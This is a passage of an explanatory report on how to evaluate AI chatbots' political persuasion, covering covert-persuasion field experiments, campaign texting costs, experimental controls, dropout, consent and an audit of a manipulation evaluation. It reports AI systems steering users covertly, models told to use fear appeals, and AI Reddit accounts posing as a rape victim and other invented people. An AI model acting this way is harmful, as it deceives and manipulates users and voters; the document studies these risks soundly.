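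The field experiment provides only weak tests of these ideas. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the service beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who had not, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time. But four weeks is a short time for familiarity to develop, and people had an average of only 1.2 persuasive conversations, too few to test repeated persuasion well.

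Velez and colleagues also tested whether more exposure led to more persuasion. They replayed each person's early conversations to predict how many openings the covert assistant would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but were no more persuaded. The test was too weak to rule out an effect of repetition. If an average of 1.2 conversations produced an effect of 0.034 SD, another 1.1 would add only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect.

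The argument from scale is harder to dismiss. If a company's chatbot served a third of voters and shifted their votes by one percentage point, the overall result would change by a third of a point, which is more than the margin in some elections. The one-point estimate is uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and it concerns an easy issue, but Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter.

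### How often people raise politics themselves

The covert assistant could raise its subject only when a conversation gave it an opportunity, and few people were thinking about that subject. It would have far more opportunities if users asked it about politics. Estimates of how often users ask AI assistants about politics vary about tenfold, mostly because they define political questions differently.

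Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used data Anthropic released for April and May and found that about 0.5% of conversations were mainly about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterm elections.

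A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has 65 conversations, each with a 0.51% chance of being about an election, has a 28% chance of having at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁶⁵ ≈ 0.28

The true figure is lower, because some people talk about elections repeatedly and others never do. In the field experiment, UBI came up in 3.4% of conversations. By the same formula, it should have reached 89% of the covert group, but it reached 60%. Evaluators should therefore count how many users encounter a topic, as well as how many conversations contain it.

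Political use also rises sharply when people have to decide how to vote. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, at least ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People were much more likely to ask for help choosing in contests that get little publicity, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

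These figures are the best evidence against the claim that chatbots are harmless because political conversations with them are rare. A voter who asks about an obscure ballot measure on the morning of the election has already raised the subject, probably has no firm view and will vote within hours. The rarity of such conversations and the fading of their effects offer little protection in that case. Velez and colleagues argue, however, that users who bring up politics are probably the ones who already follow it closely, and that their opinions are the hardest to change. Both could be true of different contests, since someone with settled views on the Senate race may know nothing about the candidates for county judge.

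Free Systems compares the half per cent with a figure from the debate over Facebook, whose executives often pointed out that political content made up only about 6% of people's feeds. Many critics replied that a service used by billions can affect elections even through a small share of its activity. That is a reason to measure political use carefully, but it doesn't show that Claude or any other chatbot changed votes. Anthropic's figures count requests from one company's users. Nobody randomly varied the answers, so the data contain no estimate of persuasion.

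The most informative experiment for an evaluator would study people who choose to ask an AI service for information. The service could randomly vary some defensible feature of its answers about ballot measures, such as whether it lists the arguments for or against first, and then survey everyone who asked. This would measure the effect on people who chose to receive the content, which neither assigned exposure nor the UBI experiment does.

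### Paying for attention

A campaign can't rely on voters to come to it. Simon (2026) writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading people is the "easy" part and the main bottleneck is getting their attention. Simon adds that changing an existing view is harder still. The experiments support the claim about attention more clearly than the claim about existing views, since open conversations have moved views on familiar policies and well-known candidates.

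Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put a price on attention. In two survey experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. To compare what each would cost a campaign, the researchers used:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / effect per person reached

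The researchers assumed that a chat had an effect of 5 percentage points, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks in their first experiment. They then tried three ways of getting people to talk to the chatbot.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
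| Paid participants on Prolific, a survey site | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues reduced the video's effect and not the chatbot's. They had asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%.

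With the median answer, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% of its measured size, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530. The experts answered a question about video, so 14% may be too low for people who volunteer to chat. But the ranking in this comparison depends more on the assumption about ordinary use than on anything the survey experiments measured. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry and call the exercise a way of setting bounds.

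The researchers also doubted that a campaign could reach enough people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The models were versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025. A more persuasive model would reduce the cost per vote, but it would not make anyone more likely to click.

In 2026, American campaigns tried using chatbots to text voters. Humans usually write the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells the service, estimates that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But the partner also says that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one per hundred texts. Both figures could be correct if the firm texts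 each voter several times. Two other firms reported a 2% response to nearly 71,000 texts, according to CMOtech.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For 100,000 voters, that means 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long exchanges. Even if each long exchange had the same 21-percentage-point effect as the open UBI conversation, the campaign would gain only about 35 to 70 supporters. The hour may include long gaps between texts.

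CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who used the chatbots mainly to make voters feel that the campaign was listening, rather than to persuade them. Low reply rates are good evidence that texting reaches few people, but they don't measure how persuasive the conversations were. To measure that, a campaign would need a comparison group.

### Election results as evidence

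Tadepalli argues that the persuasion found in studies does not carry over to the real world. Experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", in which people volunteer their attention and treat the model as a trusted source. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

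The absence of a visible swing is evidence against enormous effects but only weak evidence about smaller ones, because nobody can observe the same election without the advertisements. Republicans might have done half a point worse without them. Polls can miss by several points because pollsters reach the wrong people or misjudge who will vote, and an error that large would hide any plausible effect of AI. Persuasion that happened before the last polls would not cause a miss, since the polls would already include it.

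Spending isn't random either, because parties tend to spend more where they expect a close race or fear losing. Heavy spending and poor results can therefore go together even when the advertising helps. An unexpectedly strong Republican result would have been equally poor evidence that AI works.

The advertisements also test a different claim. The experiments that found large effects used conversations, which were a small part of the 2026 campaigns. Viewers of an AI-made video can't question it or raise objections.

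Tadepalli's other example is foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had the model write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This fits the view that getting attention is the main obstacle. But the report dates from 2024, when models were weaker, and it covers only operations that OpenAI caught. Successful operations may be better at avoiding detection, or easier to notice because more people see them, so it is hard to know which way the sample is biased.

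A campaign could get much better evidence from its own list of voters. It would pick at random who receives the chatbot's texts, and afterwards survey people from both groups without mentioning the texts. It would then compare everyone it texted, including the 98% or so who never replied, with everyone it did not. Comparing people who replied with people who ignored the text would be misleading, because those who reply are probably more interested in politics to begin with. Votes are secret, so the campaign would have to rely on what people say about their choice, but it could check public records to see whether they voted.

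## Keeping experimental control when people can answer back

A campaign that randomly chooses which voters to text controls who hears from its chatbot, but not what happens once a voter replies. Any live test has this problem. In the road-charge experiment, the evaluator can fix the model, its instructions, its first message, the number of turns and the questions asked afterwards. The evaluator can't control the resident's replies, and everything the model writes next depends on them.

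An experiment can still work when participants can reply and change the conversation. It measures the average effect of assigning people to a certain kind of chat, across all the conversations that result. The evaluator has to keep everything else the same in both groups and avoid analyses that undo the random assignment.

### What to fix before the first message

| Control | Explanation it removes | What it leaves open |
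|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, after any screening | The groups contained different people from the start | People can still leave once the chat begins |
| Placebo conversation on another topic | Chatting for ten minutes, or answering the same question twice, moved the ratings | Only one group has spent time thinking about the issue |
| One model version, with frozen instructions | The persuader changed partway through | The same model words its replies differently each time |
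| Limits on turns, length and speed | One group got more material or more time | People choose how much to write within the limits |
| Full logs | The model refused, broke down or gave away its instructions | Whether people read what it wrote |
| Preregistration, a public plan filed before the data come in | The researchers picked whichever analysis looked best | Whether the plan was a good one |

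Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used most of these controls. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and varied what people learned about the chatbot beforehand. One group saw nothing, another saw a label identifying it as an AI, and the third saw the label plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions. They screened out inattentive people before assigning groups. Their server never received the group assignments, so the model could not treat the groups differently.

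Their logs show that a fixed prompt doesn't guarantee a fixed treatment. In test runs before the study, the model refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten attempts, so the researchers reworded that policy. During the study, it still declined to persuade in five conversations, and in another it disclosed its assigned strategy.

The study had no placebo conversation, so some of the 12.6-point rise in support in the group that saw no label might have occurred without any persuasion. Only the differences between the three groups are experimental estimates.

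The lack of a placebo group is more serious when the model argues against whatever view each person starts with. Someone who gives a rating of 90 tends to give one nearer the middle the next time, and this drift looks like persuasion. Researchers can measure the drift with a placebo group, as long as they also score that group's changes as movement away from each person's starting view.

To identify the persuader, a study needs to report the model's release as well as its name. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested two releases of GPT-4o in 2025, the one from August 2024 moved opinions by 8.6 points and the one from March 2025 by 11.8. If a developer switches releases during a study, groups run at the same time remain comparable, although the result describes a mixture of two persuaders. Groups run in different months may not be comparable, because the participants may have talked to different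 releases.

Limiting the length of a conversation makes an experiment easier to control but less realistic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of chat and allowed up to six. People who knew the chatbot's aim wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label (3.4 versus 3.0), so leaving early can't explain why the chatbot persuaded them less. But because of the required minimum, the study can't show how many people would have closed the window after reading the disclosure. To measure that, an evaluator has to let people leave at any point and count leaving as an outcome.

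Preregistration can also make a null result informative. The AI label changed persuasion by 0.06 points, but an imprecise study can find a small difference even when the true effect is larger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had therefore specified in advance that they would treat any effect under 3.7 points in either direction as negligible. Their 90% confidence interval, from −2.0 to 2.1, fell well inside that range.

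Researchers may have good reasons to depart from a plan, but they should list the changes. Velez and colleagues list six in their study of covert persuasion. For example, they cancelled a second final survey because the effect in the first was very small, and therefore did not run their planned tests of how long the effects last.

### Why conversation logs can mislead

Suppose the road-charge logs show that residents who exchanged ten messages ended up less favourable than those who exchanged four. Residents who already disliked the charge may have had more to argue about, so this difference wouldn't show that long chats backfire. The evaluator randomised who had the chat, but the residents decided how long it went on. The same problem affects comparisons based on the number of questions the model asked or the tactics it used, since both depend partly on what the resident wrote.

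Adjusting for such variables can introduce bias even into a comparison that was sound. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give the example of a civics course meant to increase voting. Suppose the course interests mainly richer students in politics, and a researcher then compares only students whose interest is low at the end. The uninterested students who took the course are disproportionately poor, because it has won over many of the others. The uninterested students who didn't take it include many whom it would have won over. Since richer people vote more, the course may seem to reduce voting. In symbols:

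estimate = τ + γ × (average u with the course − average u without it)

Here τ is the course's effect at a given level of interest, u is family background, and γ is how strongly background affects voting. Random assignment makes the bracketed term zero on average for the full groups, but not for subgroups selected using something the course changed. The bias can go in either direction, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014.

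A variant of the problem arises when an outcome can be measured only for people who reply. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with white-sounding names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. Comparing how friendly the replies were would be misleading, because the two sets of replies may come from different kinds of officials. If the least friendly officials ignored the Latino names, the remaining replies would make officials seem friendlier to Latino senders than they were. An evaluator would make the same mistake by comparing the tone of residents' fifth messages when many residents never wrote a fifth.

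Logs provide sound evidence when the evaluator compares everyone in one group with everyone in another. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched participants' messages for phrases such as "not convinced" and found at least one in 15.5% of chats where people knew the chatbot's aim, compared with 7.1% where people saw no label. The disclosure therefore made people more likely to object openly, but this doesn't show that objecting protected them from persuasion.

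### Randomising parts of the conversation

To find out whether a tactic works, the evaluator has to assign it at random. The simplest way is to vary the model's instructions. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to focus on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. It was also more persuasive, and because they had assigned the instructions at random, they could attribute that difference to the instruction to focus on information.

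They also examined the link between the number of claims and persuasion across instructions rather than across individual chats, where curious participants might both draw out more facts and be easier to persuade. The average correlation was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Because that interval is wide and an instruction to use facts may also change a model's tone or confidence, the number of claims is a plausible but unproven cause of the extra persuasion.

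Randomly assigning a chatbot's instructions can also separate features that usually occur together. In the United States, people's party often predicts their opinions, so it is hard to tell whether a listener is reacting to the party or the opinion. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans talk with a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing one from the other party narrowed the gap in participants' warmth toward the two parties by 5.3 points. Everyone had a political conversation, which made it harder for participants to guess which group most interested the researchers.

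An evaluator can also randomise a single turn. When a resident first objects to the charge, the software could choose at random whether the model concedes the point or defends its position. The comparison would exclude residents who never object, but it has to include everyone whose turn the software randomised, even those who read the reply and leave. The comparison estimates the effect of conceding at that moment, including any effect of how the rest of the chat changes as a result.

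Intervening at each turn of a conversation is practical. Hackenburg and colleagues had models generate at least 12 replies for each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of two open models by 2.3 points. Choosing at random between two candidate replies would be simpler.

Replaying logged messages gives tighter control. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages from 437 conversations with the covert assistant and generated new replies to them from a model told to argue openly. A program trained to predict users' preferences scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs. The user's words were identical within each pair, which never happens in live conversations. But replay works for only one reply, because in the next logged message the user is answering the covert assistant, not the second model.

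Replay can also be a poor guide to what will happen in use. When Velez and colleagues tested the final covert instruction on 100 logged openings, the assistant mentioned universal basic income in 30% of conversations when it was supposed to argue for the policy and 23% when it was supposed to argue against it. The imbalance was larger in the first week of the experiment, when 29% of people assigned to hear arguments in favour encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those assigned to hear arguments against.

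### Coding messages and checking the coder

A large study produces far more messages than people can read, so researchers usually have a language model classify them. Suppose a coding program identifies a share *s* of the chats in which the persuader asked about the resident's circumstances, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the true share of such chats is *p*, the program reports:

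observed share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the program finds 80% of true cases (s = 0.80) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (f = 0.05). True shares of 40% and 20% in two groups then appear as 35% and 20%, so the program understates the difference by a quarter. If the true share is 40% in both groups but the program finds only 60% of cases in one of them, perhaps because that group's messages are longer, it reports 35% and 27%, a difference that comes entirely from the coding.

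An audit should therefore check each group separately. Two people should code a random sample of chats from every group without knowing the group or the resident's final rating. The evaluator can then report how often the two coders agree, and how many cases the program misses or wrongly flags in each group. It also helps to finalize the program before it codes any real data, as Velez and colleagues did, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.

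Studies often report only the correlation between the program's scores and those of human raters. For the claim counts by Hackenburg and colleagues, it was 0.87. That is good evidence that the program can tell messages with many claims from messages with few, but not that its counts are accurate. A program that found exactly half the claims in every message would correlate perfectly with raters who found them all.

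The cut-off for a category can also affect the results. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same method to check 12,681 claims, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. By that rule, 95.7% were accurate. But 284 of the 545 claims that failed had scored exactly 50, and counting those as accurate would raise the figure to 97.9%. The difference is small here, but it could be much larger in a study with more borderline claims.

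### Dropout and exclusions

Dropout can create an apparent effect even when a chat has persuaded nobody. Suppose 100 residents discuss the road charge and 100 discuss gardening. People rarely give the same rating twice, so assume that if nobody dropped out, 50 residents in each group would rate the charge 10 points higher the second time and 50 would rate it 10 points lower. The average change would be zero in both groups.

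Everyone in the gardening group finishes. In the road-charge group, 25 of the residents who have cooled towards the charge get annoyed and close the window. The average change among the 75 who remain is:

(50 × 10 − 25 × 10) / 75 = +3.3 points

If the evaluator drops the residents who left, the chat seems to have raised support by 3.3 points. Knowing everyone's starting opinion doesn't correct this error, because the two groups could have started out identical. In their study of conspiracy beliefs, Costello and colleagues assumed that people who left went back to their first rating. The same assumption here lowers the estimate only to 2.5 points, which is still too high because the residents who left had moved below their first rating.

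In general, dropout biases a group's average by this amount:

bias = share who left × (average of those who stayed − average of those who left)

The best remedy is to ask everyone the final questions, including people who leave the chat early. A "leave" button that goes straight to the last page of the survey will recover some of them, and the evaluator can offer full payment for answering. For the rest, the evaluator can use the formula to calculate how much they would have to differ from the people who answered to explain the result.

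Similar dropout rates are reassuring but don't prove that the same kinds of people left each group. In their field experiment, Velez and colleagues found that about 81% of each group answered the final survey. They also compared these respondents on 20 characteristics measured before the experiment and found no sign that the groups differed.

Excluding people after assignment carries the same risk as dropout. As in MindGames, an exclusion rule can remove more people from one group than another even when it is based on something that happened before the first message. Technical failures are usually a safer reason to exclude people, provided the failures are equally common in every group.

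Dropping people who failed to notice the treatment is risky. When Kim and colleagues restricted their analysis to the 1,456 participants who correctly identified the chatbot's stance, most effects grew, and they concluded that their main estimates were conservative. But the people who notice a chatbot's stance may differ between experimental groups, so the larger estimates could be biased. Kim and colleagues were right to use the full sample for their main results.

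Rauchfleisch and Jungherr show a better way to allow for inattention. Only 79.1% of the people who saw the disclosure of the chatbot's aim remembered it, while 1.4% of those who saw just the label thought they had seen one. Across everyone in the two groups, the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.66 points. Dividing by the difference in recall gives an estimated reduction among those who took it in:

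6.66 / 0.777 = 8.6 points

This assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who didn't remember it, which may not be quite true, but it keeps the random assignment intact.

Some participants now have AI write their side of the conversation. A detection program flagged text from 92 of the 1,500 people in this study, including 18.7% of those who wrote more than 200 words. Most of the flagged text was in the chat, after assignment, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept these people in the main analysis and removed them only as a check. Without them, the estimated effect of the disclosure rose slightly, from 6.8 points to 7.2. Using a writing task to screen for AI use before assignment would be even safer.

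### How many people a study needs

When the effect *d* is in SDs and there is no earlier rating, the formula already used for the number of people needed in each group becomes:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold, the study has an 80% chance of finding a significant result. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. As before, adjusting for an earlier rating multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − r².

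| Effect | No earlier rating | Correlation of 0.67 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation) | 120 | 67 | 23 |
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 220 | 75 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of covert argument) | 13,600 | 7,500 | 2,600 |

The effects in the first and last rows come from the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The precision of their results suggests a correlation of roughly 0.9, probably because they had up to six earlier measurements of each person's opinion. But the main comparison had only 1,154 and 1,412 people, so if the true effect is 0.034 SD, an identical study would reach significance in a two-sided test slightly less than half the time.

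Asking residents for their opinions on road charges before the chat may change how they respond to it. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the trade-off between this risk and the bias from measuring characteristics afterwards. Asking several days earlier, among questions on other policies, should reduce the risk.

The evaluator must also allow for missing answers. If 19% of people skip the final survey, as in the field experiment, getting 2,600 completed responses per group requires recruiting about 3,200 people per group. Testing whether something weakens persuasion takes more people than detecting the persuasion itself. If a warning halves an effect of 0.36 SD, the difference to detect is 0.18 SD, which takes about 480 people per group, compared with 120 for the full effect.

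### Consent and warnings

Participants behave most naturally when they know little about a study, but researchers can't ethically tell them nothing. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* summarises the limits that misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene describe. Researchers may disguise a study's exact purpose until the end, but they must tell people that they are taking part in research, get explicit consent to use their data, and take steps to avoid harming them.

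Velez and colleagues told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, but kept the assistant's instructions secret. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explained the different groups at the end and told everyone that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them. Debriefing like this matters most for people who received false or one-sided claims.

What participants learn before a chat can change the result. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Just before the chat, some participants read a short warning that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (interval 37% to 59%).

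The percentage is less reliable than it looks. The model argued against most people's starting opinions, so the change without a warning includes some drift towards the middle of the scale. The warnings reduced the change by only 2.1 points on average. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a larger reduction of 6.8 points, also about half, but they had chosen policies on which AI had been especially persuasive, and their disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions.

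The AI label probably made no difference because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Telling participants that they will chat with an AI is therefore unlikely to distort a test of chatbot persuasion, but telling them that the AI will try to persuade them could halve the effect.

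Naming the side the AI would take may add little to a general warning. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, a general warning reduced the change in opinions by 3.2 points, and a warning that named the AI's side reduced it by 3.5. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference between the warnings.

A warning just before the chat may influence people more than a line in a consent form that they skimmed or read weeks earlier. Evaluators should use the same consent form for every group and publish its wording. They could also test the wording by giving a random half of the participants a form that mentions possible persuasion and the other half a form that says only that the study concerns conversations with AI, then fully debriefing everyone.

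### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion without telling participants. They posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) argues that earlier experiments lacked ecological validity because participants were paid and knew they were being observed. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply. Replies tailored to the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics earned deltas 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies based only on the post and 9% for replies from a model trained on previously successful comments. Human comments earned deltas 3% of the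 time.

The setting was realistic, but the comparison with humans was poorly controlled. Human commenters chose which posts to answer, so the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. Each AI comment was also the one that another model rated best out of 16 drafts. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. An author annoyed by the replies might well delete a post. If none of the deleted posts led to a delta, and deletions were equally common in each condition, the 18% would fall to about 8%.

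Some of the comments also included invented life stories. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A delta for such a comment may reflect sympathy for the invented person, and the success rates don't separate the effect of that sympathy from the quality of the argument.

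The researchers defended the experiment by saying that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unworkable. They also said that they had checked every comment for harm and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

The moderators replied that users had come to debate with people and had not agreed to be experimented on. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the approved arguments to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory, feared lasting damage to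 the forum because its users can no longer be sure they are talking to people.

The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" in advance, and had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and obey Reddit's rules. The university told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*). It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but said the risks were minimal and did not justify suppressing the results. It also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

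The researchers were right that paid volunteers are a poor substitute for people who seek out an argument. But expecting people to refuse is not a good reason to avoid asking them. The moderators say they would have refused this study, although they have helped with others. Velez and colleagues later tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed that they might be exposed to it.

A similar approach might work on a forum whose moderators agreed to it. Users could sign up to receive some AI-written replies over the following months without knowing which ones. The researchers would randomly assign each post a reply from a person or an AI, ban invented biographies, count every post even if its author deleted it, and reveal the AI replies at the end. Users who signed up might be more suspicious than usual and would not represent everyone on the forum. But the comparison between human and AI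 replies would be randomised, which it was not in the Zurich experiment.

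## Auditing a published evaluation

Readers of a published evaluation can check which claims its comparison group and outcomes support. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a good study to practise on because it is large, it tested people, and the researchers published their counts. It reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

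The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion gives people evidence they can examine. The researchers measured both propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much talking to it changes people. They wanted both measures because they consider attempted manipulation harmful even when it fails.

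### What participants did

In the policy experiments, each participant considered one of three national policies. In the finance experiments, participants thought they were testing an investment platform and divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, a stronger one and one with fewer side effects.

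Participants first gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale. About a third then read six cards that favoured one option. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one option. Under "explicit steering", the instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. Under "non-explicit steering", the instructions told it not to deceive the participant or make things up.

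Participants then gave a final opinion and received two offers. One was for something free, such as signing a petition or talking to an adviser. The other let them donate a small bonus to a campaign group, invest it, or exchange it for a trial of the supplement.

Akbulut and colleagues counted an opinion as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as switched if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint. The percentages below come from their counts.

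| Domain and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened opinion | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened opinion | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
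| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: strengthened opinion | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy, both kinds of chat did significantly better than the cards on opinions and petitions, but not on donations. In finance, they did better on opinions and investment. In health, explicit steering switched more people than the cards did, but non-explicit steering strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did. Neither kind of chat clearly affected what people did about their health.

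The paper's main figures are odds ratios, which can sound larger than the differences they describe. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. For strengthened opinions in finance, the odds ratio for explicit steering is:

(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

But the shares are 49% and 17%, so the outcome was about three times as common after the chat, not nearly five times.

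### What the comparison with cards shows

The cards were also one-sided, so the experiments estimate what a chat with Gemini adds to a small set of biased cards. They don't estimate the chat's full effect, because every group received persuasive material.

The chat also let people ask questions and probably gave them more to read. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the finance chats may have worked well because conversation helped people engage with the technical details. Someone who invests more in a fund because she finally understands it has not been manipulated. The researchers acknowledge that their efficacy measure includes ordinary persuasion, which is why they call it "persuasive efficacy".

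Comparing the two kinds of chat is a better test of manipulation, since both involve the same model with the same goal. A chat in which Gemini had no secret goal and simply helped people decide would also have been useful, but the researchers ran that condition only with simulated participants.

The cards also make it hard to compare domains. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Yet explicit steering strengthened 59% of opinions in health and only 49% in finance. Health comes last largely because its cards strengthened 58% of opinions, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The researchers presented the health cards as focus group reviews and the finance cards as analysts' views, and acknowledge that people may have found the reviews more convincing.

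The model may also have been worse at talking about health. Under non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health and 4.1 in finance, and found it more repetitive in health. The researchers think the model's built-in safeguards may have made it stick closely to its instructions. The experiments can't show how much of the difference between domains comes from the model and how much from the cards.

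In finance, 1,020 people completed the card condition, compared with 1,144 and 1,145 in the two chat conditions. If each person had an equal chance of joining each group, an imbalance this large would occur about one time in a hundred, so more people may have dropped out of the card group. The paper doesn't give dropout figures for each group. But even if 124 card readers dropped out and all of them would have invested their bonus, the share of the card group who invested would rise only from 52% to 57%, still below both chat groups. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the finance results, although it could explain much of the smaller of the two gaps between the card group and the chat groups.

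### What the outcomes can stand for

The petition result depends on participants' final opinions, so it is not independent evidence that the model changed behaviour. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers define success as signing one on the side the model promoted. People who still disagreed with the model therefore could not count as successes.

This rough calculation assumes that everyone who started on the promoted side stayed there. In that case, 77% of the explicit-steering group and 69% of the card group ended up on that side. Of those people, 52% signed after explicit steering and 49% after the cards. More than half of the rise in signatures, from 34% with the cards to 40% with explicit steering, would then be the change of opinion counted a second time.

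The investment result may show that the chat made people more confident in whatever they had chosen. Participants staked their bonus on their own final plan, and the measure's definition doesn't require that plan to favour the fund Gemini had promoted. Investing also wasn't obviously a mistake, since the stake could double but lose at most half its value.

The researchers led participants to believe that the offers were real, which makes their choices more informative than answers to a hypothetical question. But the researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements. In the policy experiments, they also prevented participants from leaving the browser window, so that nobody could look up the groups. A real customer could search for the supplement's name or ask a friend.

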